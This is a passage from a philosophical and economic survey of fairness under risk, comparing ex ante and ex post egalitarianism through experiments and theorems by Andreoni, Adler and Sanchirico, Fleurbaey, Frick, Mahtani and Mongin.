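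Suppose the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A. To equalize the chances, the subject must give the other ten to family B. The experimenters then draw the winning ticket and reveal only that it is one of the subject's ten. Family B is now certain to win unless the subject changes the allocation. Someone who thinks past chances count will leave the tickets alone, while someone who looks only at the remaining chances will give five to each family. But splitting the tickets at this stage means that family A had a 75 per cent chance from the start.

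In the four main versions of the experiment, 239 subjects made their first allocations without expecting to revise them. Most commonly, in 44.3 per cent of cases, they first equalized the families' overall chances and then divided the remaining tickets equally. They equalized the overall chances and kept to that allocation in only 17.2 per cent. The switch to equal division was just as common among subjects who had already practised making decisions after the draw.

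Most subjects were not choosing at random between options they thought equally good. In a separate version, the experimenters offered to raise the prize if the subject moved all ten tickets to the family that had received fewer. Subjects refused an extra ten cents in 75 per cent of cases, and still refused an extra five dollars in 47 per cent.

Andreoni and colleagues used two tests to find out whether the switch is a mistake that people would like to prevent or what they intend. In the first, 72 subjects made four allocations with a chance to revise them, and then four more in which they could give up that chance in advance. They chose to give it up 40.6 per cent of the time, to keep it 30.2 per cent of the time, and otherwise said they did not care. These overall figures are not good evidence of regret, because subjects who had twice switched from equal overall chances to an equal division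 of the remaining tickets kept the option to revise more than half the time and gave it up only 17 per cent of the time. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to save themselves the trouble of confirming their choices.

In the second test, 46 subjects gave advance instructions for what to do if the winning ticket turned out to be one of theirs. A person who wanted equal overall chances would have repeated the first allocation, which already covered that case. Instead, 57 per cent of the instructions divided the tickets equally, and only 16 per cent kept the overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people who switch are applying a simple rule, "treat the two families equally", to whatever tickets are still in play. Several subjects explained their revision by writing that they had used the same reasoning as before.

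The tests make it unlikely that most subjects who switched were surprised by their own behaviour or wanted protection from it. They do not show that the subjects understood how switching affected the overall chances, and Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether the rule reflects a considered view or a failure to think the problem through. A simpler task, in which subjects divided the prize itself, produced similar choices, which is some evidence against confusion. The subjects were mostly students with nothing at stake, and they had not promised family B that its tickets were safe.

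The experimental results can't settle whether Ben deserves another toss, but they create a difficulty for anyone who defends Diamond's coin by appealing to common intuitions about fairness, because the most common response favours Ben over his mother. A defender of the mother has to trust people's intuitions about fairness before the draw and distrust them afterwards, and needs a reason for this other than the intuitions themselves.

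Andreoni and colleagues see the same conflict in health insurance. Before anyone falls ill, it may seem fair that everyone can buy insurance at a price that reflects their risk. Once some of those who declined fall ill, it seems unfair that insurers charge them prohibitive premiums, and voters may want to ban the practice. But if people expect a ban, they have less reason to buy insurance while healthy.

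## Fairness in final outcomes: ex post egalitarianism

Machina's mother wants to toss again because she looks at what each child can still expect, and this changes when the coin lands. A group can avoid her problem by looking at how well off people end up. It applies a strictly concave function f to each person's utility in each state, adds up the results within the state, and averages these sums by probability:

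V = p₁[f(a₁) + f(b₁)] + p₂[f(a₂) + f(b₂)] + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are A's and B's utilities in the first state, and p₁ is that state's probability. This rule is ex post prioritarianism, the simplest form of ex post egalitarianism. If f is the square root, giving Abby the treat and any toss for it both score 1, so a mother who follows the rule doesn't mind whether she tosses, and she won't toss if the ice cream would melt as a result.

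Ex ante prioritarians average over the states first and then apply f, so they differ from ex post prioritarians only in the order of these steps. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, warn that the names "ex ante" and "ex post" are misleading, because someone who judges ex post still has to choose before the uncertainty resolves and uses the same probabilities as everyone else.

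### A prospect that both people prefer

Mongin and Pivato illustrate the conflict with ex ante Pareto using numbers that suit the square root.

| Prospect | Individual | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | A | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| | B | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| Narrow gap | A | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |
| | B | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

A and B both expect more from the wide gap, so it is better than the narrow gap by ex ante Pareto. But whichever way the coin lands, the sum of square roots is 3 + 9 = 12 for the wide gap and 5 + 8 = 13 for the narrow one, so an ex post prioritarian prefers the narrow gap. This does not violate ex post Pareto, because in each state the narrow gap gives the worse-off person 16 more and the better-off person 17 less.

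Any other concave function would also reverse some pair, though perhaps not this one. Adler and Sanchirico prove this for every continuous rule that ranks outcomes impartially, respects ex post Pareto, and satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which transferring utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. Their construction starts with a prospect like the wide gap, in which everyone has the same chance of ending up in each position. If we give both people the average of 45 for certain, nobody's expected utility changes, but the inequality disappears in both states, so the rule must rank the certain option higher. If we then take a small enough amount from both people, the rule still ranks the certain option higher, although it now gives both people lower expected utility than the original prospect.

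Compensating the loser could avoid the conflict if the group can move utility between people without loss. It can then choose the wide gap and transfer 16.5 from the winner to the loser, leaving them with 64.5 and 25.5. Both do better than in the same positions under the narrow gap. In practice, compensation has administrative costs, and money may do little for someone whose loss is a serious illness. Suppose that only a third of what the winner gives up reaches the loser. Then no transfer raises the sum of square roots above 12, and the group would still choose the narrow gap. Ex ante egalitarians would also object to such a transfer. Each person is equally likely to pay or receive it, so every unit the winner gives up lowers each person's expected utility by a third of a unit.

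Ex ante and ex post egalitarianism can disagree even when A and B have opposite interests. In a case that Mongin and Pivato take from Adler and Sanchirico, one option gives A 3 and B 1 for certain, and the other gives 4 to one of them and nothing to the other, depending on a coin toss. An ex post egalitarian who adds the square roots of final utilities prefers the certain option, by 2.73 to 2. An ex ante egalitarian who adds the square roots of expected utilities prefers the toss, by 2.83 to 2.73, because it gives each person an expected utility of 2. This conflict is stronger than the one in Diamond's example, where the ex post egalitarian is merely indifferent to the coin toss that the ex ante egalitarian wants.

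### The argument for judging outcomes first

Adler and Sanchirico base their case on the *sure-thing principle*, a counterpart of independence for prospects. If two prospects have equally good outcomes in some state, we can replace those outcomes with any other pair of equally good outcomes without changing how the prospects rank. Ex post prioritarians satisfy this principle because their formula has a separate term for each state, and equal terms cancel.

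Ex ante egalitarians violate the principle that the value of what we do in one state should not depend on what people would have had in another state, which our choice does not affect. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On heads, A has 10 and B has 20, and we can give A's 10 to B, which widens the gap. If A would have had 200 and B 100 on tails, the transfer changes their expected utilities from 105 and 60 to 100 and 65, which an ex ante egalitarian counts as an improvement. If A would have had 100 and B 200 on tails, the same transfer changes their expected utilities from 55 and 110 to 50 and 115, which an ex ante egalitarian counts as worse.

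A policy can even widen the gap between people's utilities in every state while bringing their expected utilities closer together. Suppose that A and B will have utilities of 40 and 60 if a fair coin lands heads, and 80 and 20 if it lands tails. A policy changes these to 20 and 80 on heads, and 90 and 10 on tails. The gap grows from 20 to 60 on heads and from 60 to 80 on tails. But A's expected utility falls from 60 to 55, and B's rises from 40 to 45.

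Adler and Sanchirico also point out that ex ante egalitarians already accept the sure-thing principle for individuals, because expected utilities satisfy it, and so need a reason to reject it for groups. Diamond's reason was that a society should care about fair procedures. Adler and Sanchirico reply, following Broome, that equal expected utilities are a poor measure of procedural fairness. Suppose an official gives the good to whichever of A and B turns out to have less Jewish ancestry, and each is equally likely to have less. Each then has the same expected utility as with the coin toss, but the procedure is unfair.

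This is a good objection to using expected utilities to measure fairness, but B could still have a complaint when the official gives the good to A outright. Adler and Sanchirico do not deny this, because they assume that only people's well-being matters and treat fair procedure as a separate concern.

They are also untroubled by the conflict with ex ante Pareto. They see no reason why a group that cares about distribution should have to agree with the sum of its members' judgments, since each person in these examples considers only their own prospects. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow had used the same conflict in 1995 to argue for utilitarianism, and Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with either conclusion.

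Mongin and Pivato note that an ex post egalitarian will typically spend more than an ex ante egalitarian on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. These events threaten everyone slightly but end up hurting a few people very badly. The ex post egalitarian objects to that unequal outcome, while the ex ante egalitarian is less concerned because the risk beforehand is small and equally shared.

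Fleurbaey gives a less obvious example involving insurance. People at low risk of some loss are much poorer than people at high risk, and the government cannot use wealth to tell them apart. The government considers making everyone buy full insurance at the same price. If enough people are at high risk, this price is so high that low-risk people expect to do worse than they would in the market. They already had the lowest expected utility, so an ex ante egalitarian will oppose the plan. But the plan benefits everyone at high risk, as well as the low-risk people who turn out to be unlucky. It harms only the low-risk people who turn out to be lucky. Without the plan, the unlucky low-risk people would end up worst off, so an ex post egalitarian with a strong enough aversion to inequality will support it.

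### When everyone shares the same fate

In the examples so far, concern for the worse-off person can explain why the group overrules its members. Fleurbaey objects that ex post prioritarians also overrule them when nobody is worse off than anyone else. Suppose that A and B can either have 3 each for certain or take a gamble in which both get 10 on heads and nothing on tails. Each expects 5 from the gamble, and they will be equally well off however it ends. But the gamble scores only ½(√10 + √10) + ½(√0 + √0) = 3.16, while the certain option scores 2√3 = 3.46. The group therefore refuses the gamble, and would still refuse it if the certain option gave each of them only 2.6.

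The square root is supposed to express aversion to inequality, but in this case there is no inequality. It just makes the group more cautious than its members, and would do the same in a population of one. The utilities already reflect each person's attitude to risk, so it is hard to see what justifies the additional caution.

Some people think a society should be especially careful about risks that everyone shares, because bad luck would then cause a catastrophe. Fleurbaey suspects this intuition comes from worrying about later generations, whose existence may depend on the survival of the present one. In his model, the population already includes everyone whose interests are at stake, so the effects on later generations are already counted. He also notes that a group can avoid catastrophes only by concentrating risks on fewer people, which is an odd policy for an egalitarian.

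### Fleurbaey's theorem

Fleurbaey's 2010 theorem identifies the criteria that avoid this problem while keeping statewise dominance. He assumes that the group can rank all prospects consistently, that utilities are comparable between people, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. The theorem uses three axioms.

- *Statewise dominance* is the axiom that ex ante egalitarians violate.
- *Ex post Pareto* holds for all the criteria discussed so far, at least when utilities are positive.
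- *Pareto for equal risk* is ex ante Pareto restricted to prospects in which everyone has the same utility as everyone else in each state. If everyone has higher expected utility in one such prospect than in another, the first is better. Ex post prioritarians violate this axiom when they refuse the shared gamble.

Pareto for equal risk does not apply to the choice between the wide and narrow gaps, because A and B end up unequal in both. A group can therefore accept the principle and still overrule A and B in that choice.

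The proof replaces each unequal outcome with an equal one.

1. Take any outcome u, and compare it with outcomes in which everyone has the same utility x. By ex post Pareto, the equal outcome is better than u if x is high enough and worse if x is low enough. As x rises, there is a single level at which the ranking changes. If it were instead a range of levels, two different equal outcomes would both be exactly as good as u, and so as good as each other, although everyone is better off in one of them. Call this level e(u). It is the equally distributed equivalent of u.
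2. Now take two prospects, P and Q, and suppose that the average of e over the states, weighted by probability, is higher for P. Choose a number ε smaller than half the difference.
3. Make a new prospect, P⁻, by giving everyone e − ε in place of each outcome of P. In every state, P has the better outcome, so by statewise dominance P is better than P⁻.
4. Make another prospect, Q⁺, by giving everyone e + ε in place of each outcome of Q. By the same reasoning, Q⁺ is better than Q.
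5. In both P⁻ and Q⁺, everyone shares the same fate, and everyone expects more from P⁻ because ε is so small. By Pareto for equal risk, P⁻ is better than Q⁺. Since P is better than P⁻, and Q⁺ is better than Q, it follows that P is better than Q.

The group must therefore rank prospects by their *expected equally distributed equivalent*. If its ranking is also continuous, prospects with the same expected equivalent are equally good.

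The group has to average over the states even though none of the axioms requires it to satisfy independence. This is because the individuals evaluate shared risks by expected utility, the group has to agree with them about those risks, and dominance lets us replace any prospect with a shared risk.

The theorem does not determine e, and so does not determine how averse to inequality the group should be. If e is simply the average utility in each outcome, the criterion is utilitarian. If it comes from the square root, then for two people

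e(a, b) = [(√a + √b)/2]².

The group takes the average of the square roots within each state, as an ex post prioritarian would (up to a factor of 2), but it squares the result before averaging over the states. Squaring restores the units A and B use to measure their own prospects. The shared gamble is now worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, against 3 for the certain option, so the group accepts it. The wide gap is worth [(3 + 9)/2]² = 36 in both states, and the narrow gap is worth [(5 + 8)/2]² = 42.25. The group therefore still chooses the narrow gap, although both people prefer the wide one. Fleurbaey's criterion avoids only the violations of ex ante Pareto that don't involve inequality. Fleurbaey thinks the others are acceptable, because A and B would stop agreeing if they knew how the coin would land.

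Suppose that a hazard gives each person in a two-person society a 50 per cent chance of dying, and that survivors have a utility of 1 and the dead have 0. The expected number of deaths is one, however the two risks are related. If we value an outcome by averaging the square roots of the two utilities and squaring the result, it is worth 1 if both people live, 0.25 if one dies, and 0 if both die.

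| How the risks are related | Expected value | Loss compared with no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one person dies | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The risks are independent | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Both die or both live | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fleurbaey's criterion makes it most urgent to prevent the hazard that is certain to kill someone. Ex ante and ex post prioritarians treat all three hazards alike, because they consider each person's chances or final utilities separately. Fleurbaey considers this a defect. The first row supports his view, since a hazard that may kill nobody does seem more acceptable than one that is certain to kill somebody. He concedes that the last row is less intuitive. Many people would think it worse to risk losing everyone than to run independent risks, which he again attributes to the illusion about catastrophes.

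### Diamond's prospects and two equal ones

The table compares the coin and the outright gift with the equal split and the shared toss, which both treat people equally in every state. The scores use the square root.

| Prospect | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Ex ante prioritarianism | Ex post prioritarianism | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
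| Shared toss | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Outright | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Ex ante prioritarians can distinguish only the outright gift from the other three prospects, because everyone expects ½ in those three. Ex post prioritarians can distinguish only the equal split from the others. They give the shared toss no credit for leaving people equal, because their aversion to its risk exactly cancels the benefit of equality. Fleurbaey's criterion distinguishes the two prospects with equal outcomes from the two with unequal ones, as one would expect of an egalitarian who cares about results.

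Mongin and Pivato's chapter gives a different ranking, with the equal split strictly above the shared toss, but this does not follow from Fleurbaey's formula. When everyone has the same utility in a state, the equally distributed equivalent is that utility, for any concave function. The equal split is therefore worth ½, and the shared toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The last two rows matter more for Diamond's objection. The coin and the outright gift score the same by both ex post criteria, whatever concave function is used. The objection therefore applies to ex post egalitarians as much as to Harsanyi. Fleurbaey does not try to answer it with his criterion, and leaves how to include fair treatment in the utilities to later work.

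### People who are not affected

A drawback of Fleurbaey's criterion is that it lacks *separability*, the property that lets a group ignore anyone who gets the same utility whatever the group does. Utilitarianism and both kinds of prioritarianism have this property because that person's term is the same on both sides of the comparison. Fleurbaey's criterion lacks it because it combines everyone's utilities within each state and then transforms the result.

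Suppose Ann can have a utility of 2 for certain, or take a gamble that gives her 4.2 on heads and 0.2 on tails. Her expected utility from the gamble is 2.2, so she prefers it. Bob has the same utility either way. The value of each option to the group depends on how high Bob's utility is.

| Ann's option | Value if Bob has 0 | Value if Bob has 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Gamble on 4.2 or 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.93 |

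The group lets Ann gamble if Bob has 0 but refuses if he has 2, though Ann's situation is the same in both cases and Bob has no stake in her choice. An ex post prioritarian would refuse whatever Bob had.

Past generations are the clearest real example of people who face no risk and whom our choices cannot affect. If ex post egalitarianism counts them, whether we should take a risk today depends on how well people lived centuries ago. If it leaves them out, its rankings can change merely because someone has died, which Fleurbaey considers a serious failure of rationality.

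One response is to require separability at least for shared risks. Suppose that some people all face the same risk, while everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected by the choice. If the people who share the risk all expect more from one prospect than from another, the first prospect should be better. This extends Pareto for equal risk from the whole population to any part of it, including a single person. Fleurbaey shows that anyone who accepts both this requirement and statewise dominance cannot be averse to inequality at all. The following example has the same structure as his.

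| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles alone | 4.01, 2 | 0.01, 2 | 2.01, 2 |
| Nobody gambles | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both gamble | 2.99, 2.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.99, 1.99 |

By the new axiom, it is better for Ann to gamble alone than for nobody to gamble, because she expects more and Bob is unaffected. It is also better for nobody to gamble than for both to gamble, because both expect more if nobody does. So it should be better for Ann to gamble alone than for both to gamble. But whichever way the coin lands, the outcome is more equal if both gamble, and the total is only 0.03 lower. With the square root, the equivalents on heads are 2.99 if both gamble and 2.92 if only Ann does, and on tails they are 0.99 and 0.57. Statewise dominance therefore implies that it is better for both to gamble, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.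 A group with a weaker aversion to inequality faces the same contradiction if we make the differences in expected utility small enough.

Fleurbaey's general result is that the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. His premises are much weaker than Harsanyi's, since he does not assume independence and requires the group to respect unanimity only about risks of this special kind. The result is also harder for an egalitarian to dismiss. With the wide and narrow gaps, the group can foresee exactly how unequal the outcome will be, and can give that as its reason for overruling A and B. But when Ann gambles alone, nobody can foresee whether she will end up above or below Bob.

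Fleurbaey's most interesting reply is that it may be reasonable to worry about falling below one's ancestors, which is close to what people mean when they ask for sustainable development. He supports this with a family of criteria based on rank. In each outcome, the group orders the utilities, multiplies the lowest by the largest weight, the next lowest by a smaller weight, and so on. It then adds the results and averages over the states. If everyone keeps the same rank in every state, each person keeps the same weight and the formula works like Harsanyi's weighted sum, so the group can respect everyone's preferences about risk. Fleurbaey proves that rank-based criteria with positive weights, including the equal weights of utilitarianism, are the only continuous and impartial criteria that combine statewise dominance with Pareto indifference and strict Pareto for all prospects in which people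 keep the same rank in every state.

The reply depends on which criterion the group chooses from this family. Suppose that an ancestor had a utility of 1, and that someone alive today can have 12.5 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 25. The gamble has an expected utility of 13 and cannot leave her worse off than her ancestor. If the group gives the lower utility a weight of ¾ and the higher one ¼, the gamble scores 4 and the certain option 3.875, so she is allowed to gamble. Under the square-root criterion, the gamble scores 5 and the certain option 5.14, so she is not. So unless the group weights people by rank, the dead can restrict what the living do even when nobody risks ending up worse off than the dead were.

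Fleurbaey also argues that leaving out past generations would rarely cause trouble in practice, because few choices affect only people in the distant future. And a group that regrets the inequality caused by a risk may still allow it if every way of preventing it would leave people worse off. These points make the problem less important in practice, but they don't explain why Ann should need to know how well Bob lived before deciding whether to gamble. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to either return to ex post prioritarianism and accept its excessive caution about shared risks, or give up one of the other principles.

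### Comparing people by what they have

All these criteria use the same numbers to describe people's attitudes to risk and to compare how well off they are. Economists who study fair allocation often prefer to compare people's resources, and Fleurbaey hoped to extend his approach to such comparisons. He and Zuber took this up in *Fair management of social risk* (2017), with applications to unemployment benefits and catastrophic climate change. Their criteria respect statewise dominance and take account of individuals' attitudes to risk, but do not always have the form of an expected value.

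The later paper *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* identifies a difficulty that arises even before we add people's situations together. Suppose we regard two people as equally well off whenever they have the same income and face no risk. Ann and Bob will each get £100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Ann thinks this gamble is as good as £30 for certain, while Bob thinks it is as good as £50 for certain. They will have the same income however the coin lands, so by dominance they are equally well off before the toss. But if we respect their own judgments, Ann is as well off as someone with £30 and Bob as someone with £50, so Bob is better off.

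We could escape the contradiction by giving up dominance, or by overruling Ann's or Bob's judgment about the toss. We could also let attitudes to risk affect comparisons between people who face no risk. But if we still regard Ann and Bob as equally well off when both have nothing and when both have £100, we then have to say that Ann with £30 is as well off as Bob with £50, just because she is more cautious.

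## Whether agreement before the outcome should bind

A and B both prefer the wide gap before the coin lands, but ex post egalitarians overrule them and choose the narrow one. Whether a group may do this depends on why it should care about such agreement. One reason appeals to people's interests. If everyone has better prospects under one option, someone choosing only for A's sake would pick it, as would someone choosing only for B's, so it is hard to say for whose sake the group should pick anything else. Another reason is that nobody could complain. Whoever loses may regret the result, but has to admit that the group did the best it could for them with what it knew.

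### Vaccines and complaints

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, builds a theory on the second answer. Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, hold that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individuals' complaints one at a time without adding them up, so a million small complaints cannot outweigh a single very large one. Frick's *ex ante contractualism* measures a person's complaint by their prospects, not by how things turn out.

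In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, independently of the other children.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already identify by their genes.

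Suppose that a million children need a vaccine, and that a child's utility is 1 if unharmed, 0.95 with a paralysed leg and 0 if dead. Vaccine 1 leaves every child with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 0.001 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. Under Vaccine 3, about 1,000 children who can be identified in advance die, and the rest are unharmed. A contractualist chooses Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because Vaccine 3 would leave each identified child 0.95 worse off and each of the others only 0.05 better off. But Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, as ex ante Pareto requires, because it raises every child's expected utility from 0.95 to 0.999. A utilitarian ranks Vaccines 2 and 3 equally, because about 1,000 children die under either.

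Critics reply that at least one child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child will have lost as much as any of the identified children would under Vaccine 3. A defender can accept this and still point out that Vaccine 2 is not a bad choice for any particular child. Any parent would choose it, and a doctor who treated the children one by one would be right to use it each time. The philosopher Caspar Hare argued similarly in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) that if it is fine to do what is best in expectation for each individual, it should be fine to do it for all of them together.

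Some plans improve everyone's prospects and still seem wrong. Suppose researchers can cure a fatal disease only by an experiment that kills one person, whom they will choose by lot. The plan gives everyone a better chance of survival, but few people would let the researchers experiment on the person chosen. Frick requires every step of a plan to be justifiable to each person when the time comes to take it. The experiment fails this test because by the time the researchers begin it, they know who will die. Vaccine 2 passes because nobody has to pick a victim after the injections. The test gives plausible answers, but it means that good prospects at the start do not remove a person's complaint if someone must later act on the result of the draw.

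Compensation for harm raises another difficulty. Driving improves most people's prospects but badly injures a few, and we usually think the injured should be compensated. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why. If the practice was justifiable to everyone in advance even without compensation, the people it injures have no remaining complaint that compensation could address.

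### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject ex ante Pareto for some choices. Two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can make one of two medicines and give it to both. The first would leave each boy with a considerable visual impairment. The second would completely preserve one boy's sight and leave the other severely impaired, but nobody can tell which boy would keep his sight.

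| Medicine | First state (Adam, Bill) | Second state (Adam, Bill) | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Risky | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825, 0.825 |

Both boys have better prospects with the risky medicine. The argument against giving it to them goes as follows.

1. If Teresa knew which boy would keep his sight, she should choose the equal medicine, because the gain to the worse-off boy matters more than a slightly larger total.
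2. The risky medicine leaves one boy with 1 and the other with 0.65 in both states, so she would make this choice whichever state she learned was the true one.
3. If we know that we would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, we should rank them that way now.

Teresa should therefore choose the equal medicine. The third premise, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the Principle of Full Information, is close to statewise dominance. Their new contribution is to explain why the boys' prospects should not count against the principle.

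Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine that each boy has a guardian who thinks only of his interests. Suppose Teresa knows that the risky medicine will favour Adam, but Bill's guardian thinks Bill has an even chance and asks for the medicine. She can't justify giving it to Bill by saying that his guardian asked for it. Nor could she if she were as ignorant as the guardian but could have found out without effort or expense. In the original case she cannot find out, but she knows that fully informed guardians would disagree and that she would side with the one whose boy was about to lose. They conclude that the ignorant guardians' agreement is not worth much.

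In the other two cases, Teresa knows the answer or could easily learn it, so she fails Bill by relying on his guardian's ignorance. In the original case, nobody can know the answer. The guardian has made no mistake that better inquiry would have corrected, and Frick would say that Teresa owes each boy the best choice on the evidence she has. But she also has evidence about the final pattern, and if the pattern matters, she has no reason to ignore it merely because she cannot tell which boy will have which outcome.

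The first premise is therefore crucial. Utilitarians reject it, since 1 + 0.65 is more than 0.8 + 0.8, and they can accept the full-information principle without giving up ex ante Pareto. Hare's argument about treating people one by one is also unpersuasive to anyone who accepts the first premise. Once Adam has received a risky medicine, an egalitarian needs to know how Bill's risk is related to Adam's before deciding what to give Bill.

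The argument does not apply to a choice that affects only Adam. If he alone faces the risk, Teresa would want the risky medicine in one state and the safe one in the other, so she cannot know which she would choose with full information. The same is true if both boys are sure to have the same outcome.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow for Diamond's view that equal chances matter for their own sake. If he is right, Teresa must decide whether the fairness of the gamble, together with the larger total, makes up for the inequality. She can decide this without knowing which state obtains, so the principle still applies.

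Someone might object that if Adam and Bill were adults who both asked for the risky medicine, Teresa should respect their autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that it is unclear whether deferring to badly informed preferences promotes autonomy. They add that the medicine belongs to Teresa, so she does not interfere with any choice that Adam and Bill have a right to make. The second reply is more convincing, but it limits the argument, because Teresa would have no right to stop the two men if they owned the medicine and agreed to take the risk.

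Doctors may be in a different position from Teresa because they act for their patients. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms of testing slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Screening would still have saved some of the women who would otherwise end up worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor shouldn't advise a patient to do something that is bad for her in expectation. But they think public officials also have a duty to the worst off, and might move money from other services to make screening less burdensome, even if every woman's overall prospects became slightly worse.

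### Prospects depend on descriptions

Ex ante Pareto also assumes that each person has a definite set of prospects. Hare and Anna Mahtani have both pointed out cases in which someone's prospects depend on how we describe that person. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that this leaves the principle ill defined.

The problem comes from Gottlob Frege's puzzle about names. The ancient Greeks had one name for the bright object they saw in the evening and another for the one they saw in the morning. They did not know that both were Venus, so they could believe something about the evening object that they did not believe about the morning one. The same can happen with people. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (Mahtani 2020) gives the example of a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. Her receptionist says that a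 Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients but not which is which, and thinks both possibilities equally likely. She can give the whole dose to whoever came first, which gives that patient a utility of 10, or split it, which gives each patient a utility of 4.

| Label | Expects from first come, first served | Expects from splitting |
|---|---|---|
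| Alice | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

Giving the dose to the first arrival is better for both patients than splitting it if Penelope thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, but better for one and worse for the other if she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. Changing the labels removes the unanimity, although the people, the outcomes and Penelope's beliefs are the same. No change of labels could make splitting better for both. Its expected total is 8 under any labels, compared with 10 for giving the dose to the first arrival, and an option with a lower total cannot be better for everyone.

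Using only proper names does not avoid the problem, because both pairs in the table are names, and a chooser who knows people only by description may have no names to use. Agents who act on a shared compromise without ever being in contact are in this position. Mahtani also argues that choosing which labels count is a moral decision, whereas ex ante Pareto was supposed to require only concern for each person's prospects.

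She considers two ways to complete the principle. On the *subvaluationist* reading, an option is better if it improves everyone's prospects under at least one suitable set of labels. Suppose Penelope knows that Alice came first, so that one option gives Alice 10 and Belinda nothing. Penelope tosses a coin without looking at the result and decides that "the first patient on my list" means Alice if it landed heads and Belinda if it landed tails, and that "the second patient" means the other one. Each patient on the list then expects 5, which is more than 4. The same method works for any option with a higher total, so this reading is a version of utilitarianism and sets far too low a standard for agreement.

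On the *supervaluationist* reading, which Mahtani prefers, an option is a Pareto improvement only if it improves prospects under every suitable set of labels. The hardest label to satisfy is "whoever gains least from the change". The patient who gains least in Penelope's case loses 4, and the boy who gains least in Teresa's case loses 0.15, so neither risky option qualifies. Teresa can choose the equal medicine without violating the principle. When everyone shares the same fate, all labels give the same prospects, so the principle still requires a group to accept a shared gamble that everybody wants. It therefore keeps Fleurbaey's Pareto for equal risk but no longer requires a group to let one person gamble alone.

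The drawback is that the principle now has very few implications for policies that affect large populations, because almost any such policy leaves somebody worse off than the alternative would have. Vaccine 2 does not count as an improvement on Vaccine 1, because the child who gains least is one of those who die. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) objects to the supervaluationist repair because of what it would block.

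Frick needs the children's ordinary names to matter more than the label "a child who will die". This can be defended, because before the injections a doctor cannot use the label to identify a child to treat differently, whereas Penelope can give the dose to the patient in her waiting room. However, the distinction does not help with Alice and Belinda. Belinda, stuck in traffic, may know that she is the late patient, in which case she would not join the agreement that Penelope attributes to her. In *Names that contain multitudes*, Mahtani advises policymakers at least to consider whether describing the people affected differently would change their decision.

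### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far everyone has used the same probabilities. When people's beliefs differ, they sometimes agree on an option only because they disagree about the facts. Mongin and Pivato give an example with two states, in which A gives the first state a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4.

| | First state | Second state | Own expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
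| B's probabilities | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| A's utility from the bet | 20 | −10 | 8 |
| B's utility from the bet | −10 | 20 | 8 |
| Either's utility from no bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, and B expects the same gain for opposite reasons. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). A wants the bet because A thinks the first state is likely and likes its outcome, while B wants the bet because B thinks that state is unlikely and dislikes its outcome. An observer cannot consistently adopt both sets of reasons.

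In this example, a utilitarian with equal weights would favour the bet anyway, because the total is 10 in either state. The conflict is clearer if the loser loses 25. Each person still expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so both want to bet, but the total is −5 in either state. A and B can both expect to gain only because at least one of them is wrong about the probabilities.

Mongin's argument for ignoring spurious unanimity is more general. He says that a bare preference is not a reason for an observer to choose anything. An observer who may rely only on people's preferences and their reasons for them needs a way to arbitrate when those reasons conflict, and the Pareto principle doesn't provide one. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life,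 and the others want it because they are sure it won't. Mongin thinks an international organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to fund the bridge.

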